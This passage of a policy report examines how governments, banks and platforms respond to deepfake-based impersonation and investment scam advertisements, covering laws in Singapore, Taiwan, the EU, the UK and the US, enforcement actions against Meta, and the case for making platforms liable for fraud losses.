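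The police issued a second order on 27 January 2026. It extended the protection to other office holders and to anyone the police considered at high risk, including people whose impersonation had already been reported. It also extended the protection to "notable" Facebook users in general by 30 June (Ministry of Home Affairs' notice of January 2026). This is a sensible way to protect local figures, though a doctor with few followers may still not be covered until after the first fake appears.

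Cases of fraudsters impersonating government officials fell by 23%, from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026. Singapore's police credit the orders with reducing such fraud on Facebook. But the count also covers fraud on other services, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to face matching.

YouTube's likeness detection requires more work from the person impersonated. When the company opened it to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, they had to submit an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then listed videos that might contain an altered or generated version of that face, and the creator could ask YouTube to remove them. At launch, the tool did not detect cloned voices. It can find fakes that nobody has reported, but only after they are online. A politician like Cook would probably not have qualified for it when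 the fake of him appeared a few weeks later.

### Stopping the payment

Britain has unusually strict rules making banks pay for fraud. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, and a platform that sold an advertisement for the scam pays nothing.

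The rule leaves gaps, especially for investment fraud. If Wayne Luxon's £140,000 loss to a fake Martin Lewis had fallen under it as a single claim, he would have been left £55,000 short. It also excludes card payments, transfers abroad and payments to an account the victim controls. Many fake brokers have their victims buy cryptocurrency first, often through an account in the victim's own name, which may put the loss outside the scheme. The rule also doesn't cover a large company that pays a fake chief executive.

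Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. That might have helped the finance director in Singapore, who raised the alarm a day after paying, but it would have helped Annika Gustafson less, because her supposed adviser coached her for months on what to tell her bank. A fraudster who has the victim's trust can also explain away warnings in advance.

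Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a suspected fraudster. A law that parliament passed on 9 September 2026 also lets them require banks, phone companies and online services to hand over information about suspicious accounts, disable such accounts for up to 30 days (with one extension), and restrict a particular person's access to their services for up to three years. Some members of parliament worried that innocent people would lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

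The fall in transfer and card fraud in Sweden is the clearest sign that payment controls work. But pump-and-dump schemes have increased there, so some fraudsters may have moved to a method the controls don't cover.

### Arrests and prosecutions

In April 2025 Spanish police announced the arrest of six people suspected of taking €19 million from 208 victims through investment advertisements that used deepfakes of public figures. That November, with Europol's support, police in several countries targeted suspected affiliate marketers for a network that had allegedly laundered more than €700 million. The marketers' advertisements reportedly included deepfakes.

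The November operation is the more interesting of the two because affiliates supply victims' phone numbers to many call centres at once. Arresting a successful affiliate may cut off several buyers, while closing one office in Tbilisi removes only one. But a commission of $1,000 per depositor will attract replacements.

The other large cases, which involve supplements in Europe, fake executives in New York and a romance fraud in Taiwan, have no confirmed connection to deepfake advertisements. Arrests and charges are much easier to find than convictions, partly because the cases are recent and the suspects, victims and bank accounts tend to be in different countries.

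Meta has also taken advertisers in Brazil and China to court over fake celebrity endorsements, according to Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams*. In September 2026, Meta announced action against 3.7 million scam-linked pages and accounts in partnership with Singapore's police, which it presented as a shift from removing single accounts to dismantling whole networks (CNA's *Meta takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026)). The large number suggests that fraudsters can create accounts easily, so how quickly they replaced these would be a better measure of success.

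### What the law required by December 2026

Several of the best-known laws were not yet fully in effect on 5 December 2026, or depended on further decisions.

| Law | Who must act | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, orders on impersonation | Meta | Now | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day |
| Singapore, social media code | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | Compliance due by 31 January 2027 | S$1 million |
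| Taiwan, fraud prevention act | Six large platforms | Now | NT$25 million for missing the 24-hour removal deadline, NT$100 million overall |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Now | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, AI Act labelling duty | Whoever publishes a deepfake | Since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, phone companies, platforms | Once the minister has designated each sector | Over A$50 million |
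| UK, fraudulent advertising duties | Largest social networks and search engines | Once Ofcom, the regulator, has listed the services and issued a code | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

Singapore's September law raises the maximum fine for breaking an order or a code to S$10 million, about $7.8 million, and the daily fine to S$300,000. The new social media code requires platforms to check advertisers against government records, block financial firms without a Singapore licence, and look for links that hide their real destination (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). Hiding a link's destination is similar to cloaking, but the link check will not detect the scam if the platform follows the link and sees only a harmless white page.

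A companion code requires messaging services to warn users about unknown accounts, such as by showing the account's country and creation date. This might have helped both the finance director and the businessman who met a fake prime minister, since both frauds began on WhatsApp. The code covers Google Meet but not Zoom, where both victims went next.

Singapore's police say scam cases on online services fell by 37% in 2025, after earlier codes took effect in June 2024. The figure compares two years but doesn't compare Singapore with a similar country that had no codes, so other causes could account for part of the fall. People in Singapore still lost S$410.6 million to scams of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

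Taiwan's fines have been much smaller than the ones it threatened. Meta paid about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, which is 0.2% of what it used to earn in Taiwan each year from advertisements that broke its rules. The largest fine, NT$15 million, followed 23 cases in which Facebook failed to disclose who had sponsored an advertisement, according to the Taipei Times (July 2025). In August 2026 Taiwan fined Meta another NT$10 million, half of it for breaking the rule that advertisements must disclose AI-generated or deepfake images of people. Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99% of cases in time (SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*).

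Opposition legislators in Taiwan thought the fines were far too light. According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they put the average at NT$31,000 (roughly $1,000) a case, while people in Taiwan had lost NT$164.3 billion to fraud in two years. They want platforms to set up local branches that could share liability for such losses.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including ones in which AI-generated impersonations of public figures claim to have profited from an investment. Millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests verifying advertisers, improving tools for reporting scams in bulk and exchanging warning signs with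 banks.

A fine of 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue would exceed $12 billion. Poland had asked in August for a fine of €250 million, according to Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026). Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not made a final decision, despite the headline of the Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. The investigation had taken more than two and a half years, and a fine would not compensate victims.

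The AI Act's labelling duty will do little against criminals, because a fraudster willing to steal €75,000 has no reason to label his deepfake of a finance minister. It may still help indirectly if honest advertisers label their synthetic presenters, because unlabelled ones would then look more suspicious.

In the United States, most of the activity has been bills and state laws. In February 2026 two senators introduced the SCAM Act, which would require platforms to verify advertisers. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a House bill from November 2025, would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. Pennsylvania made it a felony in July 2025 to create or distribute a digital forgery of a person in order to defraud someone. Heavier sentences matter only if police can reach the offender, which is the main difficulty when a call centre is abroad.

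Voluntary agreements have imposed weaker obligations. In 2025 Hong Kong's financial regulators dropped wording that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. They instead accepted a voluntary charter that Meta's staff had helped draft. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators pointed out that they had no authority to require verification anyway.

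### Suing the platforms

Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate, brought a private criminal prosecution against Meta in Western Australia in 2022, but federal prosecutors took it over and discontinued it in April 2024. He also sued Meta in California over scam advertisements that used his likeness.

Meta's main defence there was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else supplied. On that view, the fraudster is responsible for the fake Forrest, not Meta. Forrest argued that Meta's advertising tools had helped shape the advertisements and determine who saw them. In June 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, because the parties disputed whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the content. The ruling did not establish that Meta was liable.

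Generative advertising tools make that dispute more important. If a fraudster runs an AI-written version of his advertisement, like those Meta's software offered Horwitz, it is harder to argue that he supplied all the content. A platform could reply that the software only rephrased what he gave it and did not detect that the offer was false.

State and territorial governments argue instead that Meta deceived its users about their safety or knowingly profited from fraud. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of exposing users to fraud "knowingly and intentionally", and Rhode Island followed in 2026. Meta disputes the Virgin Islands' allegations. These claims may avoid Section 230 because they concern Meta's own conduct and promises. They also depend more on the leaked documents, since it matters what Meta's staff knew.

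### Whether platforms should pay for losses

The economic case for liability is that a platform can often prevent a scam more cheaply than its victims can, but earns money if it doesn't. British banks have a reason to question a transfer because they may have to refund it, while the platform where the victim saw the fake Lewis has already been paid. Meta's staff estimated that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Their highest estimate for verifying every advertiser worldwide comes to about $9.9 billion in the first year, so liability in just part of Meta's market might nearly justify the expense.

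Fines could have a similar effect if they were large enough, as the fine threatened in Taiwan was. But fines go to the state, while liability would compensate people like Des Healey and rise automatically with the amount fraudsters stole.

The strongest objection to making platforms pay for the scams they miss is that they would block honest advertisers too. If 100 out of 1,000 new advertisements are scams, software that catches 90% of the scams but also blocks 5% of the honest advertisements would stop 90 scams and 45 honest advertisements, so a third of the advertisements it blocked would be legitimate. A platform that pays for every missed scam, but owes nothing to businesses it blocks by mistake, has a reason to make the software even stricter. Giving advertisers a right to a quick human review would reduce the harm, but it would cost money.

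Verification relies less on the software's guesses, but small businesses may find it a nuisance. A company that works with Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If Meta passed that on, it would add 40% to the cost of a first $50 campaign but almost nothing to the costs of an affiliate who earns $1,000 per victim, so the charge would deter small businesses rather than scammers. Meta could absorb the charge, or collect it only after an advertiser had spent a certain amount, as long as it still checked the advertiser's identity first.

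In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a narrower form of liability in new payment rules, which do not apply yet. Banks would have to refund customers in certain cases, such as when a fraudster had impersonated the bank. A platform would have to reimburse the bank if it had failed to remove fraudulent content that someone had reported to it. This protects platforms from paying for scams they didn't know about and gives them less reason to block honest advertisers. However, fraudsters can replace a deleted advertisement with a new version, as they did with Amron's. If the duty covers only the specific advertisement reported, a platform could promptly remove each reported version and owe the buyers nothing.
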